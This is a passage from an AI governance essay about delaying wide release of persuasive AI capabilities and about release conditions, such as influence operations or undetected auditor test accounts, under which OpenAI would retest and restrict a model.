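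A short delay could be part of the same design. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports limited efforts to lengthen it, as long as people use the time to prepare. If a persuasion test gave several months' warning before an election, social networks could improve their checks on fake accounts and officials could plan how to answer false claims about voting. Protection against misuse of open-weight models would have to come mostly from this kind of preparation.

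Monitoring can also inform the release decision. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. For manipulation, it could name such conditions in advance. For example, OpenAI would have to retest the model and restrict access until it had better safeguards if an influence operation that relied on the model's own persuasiveness reached Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, or if auditors found that OpenAI was catching fewer than half of their test accounts.
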